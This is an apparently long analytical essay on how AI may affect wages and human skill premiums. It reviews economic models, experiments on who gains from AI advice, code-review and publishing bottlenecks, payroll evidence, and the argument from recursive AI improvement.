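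Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone must outbid AI firms for them. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, object that AI might use up these resources before people could start. Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds for wages alone. He replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That helps people who own land more than people whose only income is wages.

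Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how a fixed resource lowers wages. He uses a standard formula,

output = *T* × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

where *T* is the level of technology and labour includes AI workers. If labour and capital both increase a thousandfold while land stays fixed, and *c* is 0.1, output rises only about 500-fold. Output per worker halves, and so does the wage. Better technology could offset this, in this case by doubling productivity, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

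Even a small dependence on a fixed resource can end wage growth. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10% of output to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years instead of growing forever, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Comparative advantage does not protect workers in these models. Noahpinion concedes that it keeps people well paid only if AI faces a limit that people do not, such as a shortage of chips. If people and AI need the same energy and land, the owners of those resources may earn more by supplying AI. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but people found more profitable uses for the city land and labour that horses required. The post therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. It also argues that chips may remain a tighter limit than energy, because the cost of a chip factory has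 doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

Scarce land would lower both workers' wages, perhaps from 10 to 5 for the scheduler and from 30 to 15 for the scout. The scout would still earn three times as much as the scheduler, but if living costs were 8, only the scout could live on her pay.

### Living costs and the cost of employing someone

Restrepo's formula allows wages to fall below living costs. In a world without AI, wages that low could not last, because people would die or have fewer children until labour became scarce again. Barnett points out that AI removes this limit. If an AI could do a person's job on $2 of electricity a day, and firms could make as many copies as they liked, the daily wage could fall towards $2 even if food cost $10.

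Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Benzell gives a 71% chance that average wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. These forecasts are personal judgments and do not follow from a model. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people could live better even as wages collapsed, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. Their argument depends on who owns the AI and its compute. The three run a company that aims to automate work.

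The models also leave out the fixed costs of employing a person, such as workspace, insurance and supervision. Fradkin asks what a person would do in an automated chip factory, where she would need food and might not produce enough to cover her costs. An employer may also have to slow the machines so she can keep up.

Such costs can magnify small differences between people. Suppose Tom's work is worth 10 and Rosa's is worth 12, and employing either has a fixed cost that the employer subtracts from the wage:

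| Fixed cost | Tom's wage | Rosa's wage | Rosa's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 40% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 200% |
| 11 | No job | 1 | – |
| 13 | No job | No job | – |

Rosa is 20% more productive in every row. As the fixed cost rises, her advantage first earns her a much larger premium, then determines whether she has a job, and finally has no effect.

Initiative could also earn a premium by lowering the fixed cost. If Tom needed 9 units of supervision and an equally productive colleague who worked without instructions needed only 3, Tom would earn 1 and his colleague 7. This advantage would last only while supervising people remained expensive, and AI may be able to supervise them more cheaply too.

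## Experiments on who gains from working with AI

Economic models give different predictions about pay gaps largely because they are built on different assumptions about what people still add when AI does part of the work. Experiments can measure this for particular tasks. When researchers set the task, AI usually helps weaker performers most, which narrows the gap in results. But the gap can stay wide or grow when people must decide how to instruct an AI or which of its suggestions to act on. This pattern has exceptions, and it comes from comparing separate experiments rather than from any single one.

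### Knowing when to trust oneself

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Accurate estimates improved a participant's chance of a $5 bonus. About two-thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI, an image-recognition model from 2018, was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

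Ability in this study is the share of faces a person classified correctly without AI. Calibration is how close that share was to the person's average confidence. Someone who feels 75% sure on average and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated. About 80% of the participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. The estimates imply these gains, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

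| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| High ability | 5.4 | 2.7 |

People with less ability had more to gain from the AI's advice, but they gained most if they knew they needed it. Overconfident people did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, apparently because they overruled it, while underconfident people did relatively badly where it was wrong.

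Among people without AI, calibration made no detectable difference to accuracy. It helped only when people had AI advice to weigh, so in this task it was a complement to AI. That may not last as AI improves. Even with the 2018 model, 68% of the people who had AI would have done better by copying its answer every time, which requires no self-knowledge. If an AI were better than everyone at every kind of photograph, everyone would do best by copying it, and calibration would add nothing.

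AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people. Without AI, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 percentage points. With AI, it was 3.9 points, about a third smaller. Caplin and colleagues calculated that it would have been 2.3 points if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, nearly doubling the reduction. Better calibration would narrow the gap because less able people also tended to be worse at judging their own ability.

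That last figure comes from a simulation, because nobody in the experiment was trained in calibration. But such training seems possible, as Caplin and colleagues cite programmes that improved calibration in less than an hour. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had help calibrating their confidence ended up more accurate than the AI that advised them, while people without that help did not. The people who had help were already slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice (78% against 75%), so the help may also have made them think more carefully. If an hour's training is enough, calibration is unlikely to stay scarce and earn a lasting premium.

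Using AI could also worsen people's calibration, as it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and others in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

Unaided accuracy and calibration may also affect how much experts gain from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph study, used data from an experiment by Agarwal and others in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Accuracy was measured by agreement with a panel of five experts, and AI raised it only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI than equally calibrated colleagues. Those whose calibration was one standard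 deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues, a difference about as large as the average gain.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the photographs. The link with calibration appears only after adjusting for accuracy, and it could easily be due to chance when Martin uses another standard measure of calibration. He also did not commit to the analysis in advance. Expertise did not guarantee that the radiologists used AI well. According to Caplin and colleagues, the original study concluded that the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists but did not improve their performance, because they combined its predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

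### Novices and experts on assigned tasks

The gap narrowed in the photograph study, as it did in a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which novices gained most from an AI assistant. Customer-support staff don't have to look for problems, because customers bring them. If AI helps with the answer, a newcomer can do more of what others learned from experience. Caplin and colleagues also cite a study of health-insurance brokers, in which an AI tool improved retirees' choices by $278 on average and reduced differences between the brokers.

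These studies compare people who do the same job, so the result may not extend to the whole labour market. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, ran an online experiment with a representative sample of working-age people in the United Kingdom, encouraging some participants to use ChatGPT and discouraging others. ChatGPT raised productivity in every task, with larger gains on complex tasks and smaller gains on ambiguous ones. It mostly narrowed performance gaps within occupational groups, but not between them. AI could therefore narrow the gap between novice and experienced accountants without narrowing the gap between accountants and cleaners.

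### Instructing an agent

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that would bargain for them over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a car elsewhere for $22,000, so a deal had $4,000 of gains to divide. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer gained $3,000 and the seller $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could rehearse as often as they liked and earned a bonus based on their agents' gains.

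The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results varied at least as much when AI agents bargained on people's instructions as when people bargained with each other directly. All the participants had the same goal, and the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. If the instructions had not mattered, results would have differed only because of random variation in the AI's output.

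The writers' measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and the text of their instructions explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, adds that 73% of the variation could be predicted from who wrote the instructions. These shares overlap because writers' traits affect the results through what they write. The strongest predictors among the measured characteristics were demographics, negotiating experience and behaviour in other economic games.

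Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues what one wants, and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality. It seems to differ from ordinary bargaining skill, since the gap between men's and women's results reversed when agents bargained for them.

Machine fluency is also different from initiative, since the researchers told everyone what to aim for. In bargaining, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, so if everyone got equally better at instructing their agents, their gains would mostly cancel out. Fluency in telling an agent how to build or repair something, however, could add to total output.

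Some approaches that work in human negotiation also work in instructions to AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains. Some participants also used technical tricks that work only on AI. People could therefore get ahead by knowing about negotiation or about AI, though it is unclear how long the technical tricks will work.

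Better AI models made little difference in Imas and colleagues' car experiment, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found almost the reverse. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI, Claude, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents traded their belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

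Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker model did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair.

The two experiments' results may differ because of who designed the strategy. In the car experiment, people wrote a complete plan. In Anthropic's market, Claude asked them what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes, which left less scope for skill in giving instructions. Such an interview substitutes for machine fluency, so if it became standard, results might depend more on which model people could afford. However, Anthropic sells both models, and 69 volunteers trading with their colleagues are a small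 and unusual sample. The market experiment also compared aggressive instructions only with all others, so it could have missed subtler differences in how well people wrote them.

### Leading a team of AI agents

People also differ greatly in how well they get information from AI agents. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six human teams and six AI teams through puzzles, such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Each team had a leader and three followers, and the clues were spread among them. The leader had to ask the right questions, combine the answers and decide before time ran out.

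Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders who did well with human teams also tended to do well with AI teams. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation between the two scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two tests ranked people identically. It was still 0.69 after adjusting for skills such as solving the puzzles alone.

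Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with both human and AI teams, but did not use more words. They scored higher on tests of intelligence, economic decision-making and recognising emotions, and did not differ from others in age, gender or education. Being positive helped only with human teams. People who overestimated their own performance were keener to lead AI agents, so those most willing to lead them may not be the best at it.

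Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to measure human leadership and did not compare leaders' results with and without AI, so their experiment does not show who gains from AI. The AI agents played human followers, each with only some of the clues. A firm could give all the clues to one AI, which might solve the puzzle without a leader. The large differences between leaders would matter most where firms cannot easily bring information together, for example because people know things they have never written down.

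### Choosing which advice to follow

The clearest evidence of AI widening a performance gap comes from small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

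The two groups differed in which advice they put into practice, though they seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice. Suppose an AI adviser gives two shopkeepers the same six ideas. Two of the ideas would each raise profits by $50 a month, and the other four would each lower them by $20. A shopkeeper who adopts the two good ideas gains $100 a month, and one who adopts two bad ideas loses $40. If their profits were equal before, the AI's advice has created a gap of $140 a month between them.

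In this example the AI finds the possible improvements and the owner only chooses among them, so the gap comes from payoff judgment rather than opportunity judgment. A better AI could narrow the gap by leaving out the bad ideas. Past performance is a rough guide to judgment, because some of the more successful owners may have had more savings or better locations, which would have let them carry out ideas that others could not afford.

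### Traits that made no reliable difference

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found no reliable sign among 240 Americans that people who enjoy thinking, or who know more about AI, rely on it differently from others. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, and chose each time whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

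Neither need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking) nor AI literacy reliably predicted how often people delegated. People who generally trusted automation or thought the AI was accurate delegated more, and those who were confident in themselves delegated less.

After each answer, people changed their opinion of the AI only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried their opinions over to unrelated tasks. Someone who finished one task rating the AI 10 points higher than another person did would start the next task rating it about 3 points higher.

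The result counts against the idea that thoughtful people will use AI less. It leaves open whether they gain more from it, because Biswas and colleagues measured how often people delegated, not how much they gained. Two people who each delegate half of their questions could gain different amounts if one delegates questions she would have got wrong and the other delegates questions she would have got right.

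### Why gaps narrow or widen

The table leaves out the leadership and delegation experiments, which did not measure how AI changed the gap between people.

| Task | AI | What people decided | Effect on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging ages | Image model from 2018 | Whether to trust an answer | Narrowed by a third |
| Reading X-rays | From 2023 or earlier | Whether to trust an answer | Narrowed slightly |
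| Customer support | From 2023 or earlier | How to answer a customer | Narrowed, as novices gained most |
| Assigned online tasks | ChatGPT in 2023 | How to use it for the task | Narrowed within occupations but not between them |
| Bargaining over a car | From 2025 or earlier | The agent's whole strategy | At least as large as in human bargaining |
| Running a business | GPT-4 | Which advice to act on | Widened |

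AI can narrow the gaps between people who face the same problem, because its answer replaces much of the skill that used to separate them. It can widen gaps when people choose what to do with it, by making good choices more profitable and bad ones more costly. How advanced the AI is does not seem to explain why the effects differ. According to one theory, inequality falls at first and rises only once AI improves, but ChatGPT narrowed gaps in Britain at around the same time as GPT-4 widened them in Kenya.

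Several results don't fit this pattern neatly. The Kenyan owners could choose their own questions, but the questions don't appear to have caused the gap. Anthropic's employees could choose how their agents should bargain, but whether the tactics were aggressive or gentler made no clear difference. The photograph study fully specified the task, yet AI gave well-calibrated people an advantage over others of equal ability. Differences in judgment can therefore still matter on assigned tasks if people have to decide when to accept an answer.

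The studies also differ in ways other than who chose the task. The Kenyan owners risked their own money and often had to carry out the advice themselves, while the people judging photographs only moved a slider. A direct test would randomly assign similar people to four groups, varying whether they had AI and whether they chose their own problem. If AI narrowed the gap among people with assigned problems and widened it among those who chose their own, or the reverse, freedom of choice would be the likely cause.

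### Output and pay

Most of these experiments were short and measured output, which can change very differently from pay. Suppose AI raises the number of complaints a novice resolves from 10 a day to 14, and the number an expert resolves from 18 to 19. At $10 per complaint, the novice's daily pay rises from $100 to $140 and the expert's from $180 to $190, so the gap falls from $80 to $50. But if the firm has no more complaints than before, it needs fewer workers, and competition for the remaining jobs might push the rate down to $6. The novice would then earn $84 and the expert $114. The gap would shrink to $30, but both would earn less than before AI.

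The Kenyan trial comes closest to measuring pay, because owners live on their profits. But the gain there, like the gain from initiative training in Togo, might be smaller if every business had the same help, because competitors could copy the best ideas and lower their prices. None of the experiments measured the labour share.

The AI in these experiments is also old by the standards of December 2026. The newest model named in any of them is Opus 4.5, which Anthropic used a year earlier. Newer agents make more choices themselves, which might make careful instructions unnecessary or make each instruction matter more.

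Cognitive endurance could hardly have given anyone an advantage in the photograph study, because people's accuracy in the pilot sessions did not decline over 100 photographs. The Kenyan business owners had the most freedom to start something new, but Otis and colleagues compared them by past performance, which depends on much more than initiative.

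## Records from workplaces and labour markets

Workplace records cover much longer periods than those experiments. They show that AI helps people produce code and scientific papers faster than others can read them. Careful reading has therefore become scarce, but there is little sign that it has become well paid. One company let AI do much of the reading, and academic publishers have limited how much each author may submit.

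### Code that outgrows its reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

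The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The table combines the study's figures for volume and for reviewing, so its numbers are approximate.

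| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, including more reviews with comments, but they covered a smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar ones by the same author.

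He and his colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Attention clearly limited how much code people could review thoroughly. The company still reached its target, because AI took over much of the reviewing and, towards the end, the company let some changes through automatically.

We cannot tell from the records how much the missing human attention was worth. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. If AI caught nearly everything that reviewers used to catch, careful reviewing was becoming easier to replace just as it became scarcer. If problems are building up in code that nobody has read, the company may badly need its careful reviewers later, which would fit Catalini and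 colleagues' model of verification.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra output came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and estimate that it multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once, and could have come from AI or from something else. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so other firms would probably gain less.

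*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker version of the same tendency in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same proportion as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with much heavier signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work even in early 2024, so AI does not fully explain the low figure.

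AI can also help people review, though this does not necessarily save attention. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. Most also checked whether AI-written comments were valid. A tool that adds comments for people to check may fail Simon's test, which requires it to absorb more information than it produces. The study found no evidence that reviewing with AI eliminates the difficulty of coping with the volume. This may partly be because the most overloaded developers are the keenest to try it.

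### More code, but fewer finished products

Reviewing is only one of the steps between writing code and giving people something they use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared AI users with similar developers and measured activity by the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work with the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

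The gains from AI shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, AI users started 50% more projects but released 30% more software. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total downloads did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link, in which the slowest human step limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. To see what such a low figure implies, suppose AI and people are equally important at the start. A standard formula with this elasticity is

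output = (½ × AI^−3 + ½ × people^−3)^(−1/3)

The table shows what happens if human effort stays at 1 while the amount of AI grows.

| AI | Output | Value of one more unit of human effort | Share of output that pays for human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 99.9% |

Output never rises by more than 26%, however much AI the firm adds. Human effort strongly complements AI here, and competition would give almost all the income to workers. In Restrepo's model, the labour share instead falls towards zero because AI can eventually do every kind of bottleneck work.

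The formula does not account for AI taking over the human part of the process, as it began to do with reviewing at He and colleagues' company. An elasticity estimated from the tools of the past few years may therefore be too low for later ones. The value of human effort in the table also depends on each unit of output keeping its price. If people have no time for more apps, additional releases may be worth little, and the scarce attention is then the users' rather than the developers'.

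Part of the gap between 180% and 30% may also come from what the two figures count. A developer whose AI agent saves its work every few minutes makes more commits without necessarily getting more done, and some projects were never meant for release.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

AI may also come to produce scientific ideas faster than people can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science and discusses how to check the large number of AI-generated ideas it expects and how to keep peer review working. These are expectations based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, not measurements.

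If untested ideas do pile up, the reason may have little to do with attention. A biologist with fifty promising hypotheses may need laboratory space, a grant or six months for the cells to grow. In that case the benefit goes to whoever owns the laboratory, unless she is unusually good at picking the hypothesis that will work. That skill becomes more valuable as the list gets longer, unless AI can rank the hypotheses equally well.

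### Rationing readers

Academic publishing has had to openly limit the demand for readers' attention. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteers to screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That last month's papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Boboris attributes part of the increase in submissions to AI.

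On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit restrains only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so the total can still rise if more people submit one or two.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The organisers knew that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had risen from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. STOC limited each author to five submissions, and its public list then showed 1,665.

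Other publishers use different limits:

| Publisher | Limit | Related figure |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers a month per submitter | Submissions doubled in two years |
| STOC | 5 papers per author | About 800 submissions before, 1,665 now |
| American Journal of Political Science | 3 papers per author in any twelve months | Submissions up 19% in a year |
| CVPR, a computer-vision conference | 25 papers per author, and at most 1 with no qualified reviewer among its authors | – |

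*New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) mentions a scholar who submitted six papers to the American Journal of Political Science in four months. The editors do not know of anyone who has recently published more than three papers in the journal in a year, so they expect the cap to exclude very little they would want to publish.

Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects that such limits hold science to the amount volunteers have time for, even though AI now lets scientists move from one question to the next in days. She has a point if most of the additional papers are good. But readers also have limited time, and an unread paper has little effect. A better filter, whether run by people or AI, would help more than a strict limit or no limit.

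These limits also show that an ability can be scarce without being well paid. Because arXiv uses volunteer moderators and a quota, more submissions give the moderators more work but no pay. If it charged authors for each submission and paid moderators from the proceeds, more submissions would raise their pay. CVPR comes closer to rewarding the ability. Under its *2027 Author Guidelines*, researchers who have not had a paper accepted at a recognised venue may submit only one paper between them unless a co-author has had one accepted. An experienced researcher is therefore worth having as a co-author partly because she is qualified to review, though this may reward her past publications more than her concentration.

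STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper, as evidence that authors understand what they submit. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Because of AI, a paper no longer proves that its author could have written it, and the video partly restores that evidence. However, reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and 1,665 of them would take at least 555 hours to watch.

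### Who gets more from AI

If reading and choosing have become the scarce steps, people who are better at them should stand out in usage records. In the March edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts the difference in success at about 10% for people who had used Claude for at least six months. The data came from a million conversations in February 2026, and the gap remained after adjusting for task, AI model, country and purpose.

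Anthropic interprets this as a learning curve, in which people develop better habits with practice. But people who get poor results are more likely to give up. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If all of the first half but only a fifth of the second are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users average 77%. Experienced users would then succeed about 10% more often than new ones even if nobody had learned anything.

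Following the same people over time helps more with this problem than comparing tasks of the same type, because people doing the same type of task may still differ. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and was higher still among those who had used it more. The quarter of developers who used AI most had roughly tripled their output by the ninth month, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

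Agency might explain why some people used AI so much more than others, since the company gave everyone the same tools and the same target. But higher productivity may also lead to more AI use. Someone with a large project and few meetings writes more code, and so uses more AI, than a colleague who spends the month helping customers. Developers who adopted AI early were far more productive than the rest before they had it.

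The evidence is mixed on whether work experience helps people benefit from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers with data up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found no reliable difference between junior and senior engineers. Their data run to 2026, when AI agents could do much more of the work, so newer tools may have helped juniors catch up. It is equally possible that a company that hires carefully has few juniors who would use AI badly.

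Managers had the largest gain in the company, about 86%. The comparison included only 42 managers, and many had written little code before, so even a small increase would look large as a percentage. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect if AI supplied implementation skill to people who already knew what they wanted built. These managers might become more valuable, or they might just need fewer engineers.

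The gain also varied by type of project, from about 44% in newer codebases to only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, in those dating from before 2022. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, and a developer who remembers them may have an advantage over AI. But the study could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of its older technology. A newcomer with excellent judgment would also lack those memories.

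### Hiring and pay

None of these records includes changes in salaries, but they do include spending on AI, an input that competes with human labour. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer cost the company $12,000 a month throughout, people's share of the combined cost would have fallen from 99.7% to 93%. That is a small change for a doubling of output, though shareholders or customers may have gained from the extra output rather than developers.

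In the original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. The decline was largest in occupations where AI tends to do the work rather than assist a person. Pay changed much less than employment.

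Employers may now be paying for judgment, which older workers have had more time to develop, but there are several other possible explanations. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and made it more expensive for firms to expand. Many technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had more staff than they needed. A firm in either position can save money by not recruiting graduates, which is easier than dismissing people it already employs.

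Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same firm. If higher interest rates made a firm cut every kind of job by 10%, the comparison would remove that effect. They also found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms. But the comparison would still include the effect of a firm cutting back after hiring too many young programmers in particular, because programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

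Even if AI caused the whole decline, seniority is a poor measure of judgment. Older workers know their firm's customers and systems, have colleagues who trust them and may be expensive to dismiss. Workers gain these advantages with time at a firm, whether or not they have good judgment.

Average pay can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a team has five senior workers earning $150,000 each and five juniors earning $70,000 each, for an average of $110,000. If the firm lets three juniors go and does not replace them, the average rises to about $127,000. The firm then seems to have started paying more for experience, although nobody has had a raise.

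Researchers looking for a real pay premium for judgment would need to compare people of the same age and seniority in the same job. They could measure decision-making with a test like Caplin and colleagues' Assignment Game before a firm adopts AI, then track pay afterwards. If good decision-makers' pay rose more than that of equally senior colleagues, interest rates and past hiring mistakes would be unlikely to explain the difference. Initiative would be harder to study this way, because the people who show the most of it may leave to start their own firms and drop out of the payroll data.

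## Tests of AI's own initiative and judgment, and the argument from recursive improvement

Even if payroll data showed a premium for judgment, it would last only while AI had worse judgment than the people earning it or cost more than they do. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best AI can now match or beat experts at choosing experiments when a score soon shows how well each one worked, but it still seems worse at choosing which questions to study. According to the argument from recursive improvement, people will lose that advantage too, because AI will do the research that improves AI.

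### The argument in four steps

Recursive improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Applied to the value of human traits, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI takes over AI research, including the choice of what to try.
2. AI therefore improves faster.
3. AI overtakes people at judgment and initiative, as it did at execution.
4. Differences between people in judgment and initiative stop affecting output.

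Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how execution changed at the company. Staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–26 had agents that could write entire files.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical predictions. Step 4 is partly empirical too, because it does not follow from the others. In the chair-designer example, a person could add a lot to an AI that spotted 90% of opportunities, as long as she noticed some that it missed. AI with excellent judgment might also cost too much to use everywhere.

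Step 1 has to include choosing what to try, because otherwise the people making that choice would limit the speed of research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and running experiments and two for deciding what to try. If AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so research could speed up at most fivefold.

Automating all of it would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before. The time needed to produce the next generation then depends on how much the work grows:

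| Generation | Each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Each takes 3 times as much work as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

In the middle column, progress accelerates until something else, such as the supply of chips, limits it. In the right-hand column, progress slows even though AI does all the research. AI might still overtake human judgment eventually, but people would have much longer to adapt.

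### Research that AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

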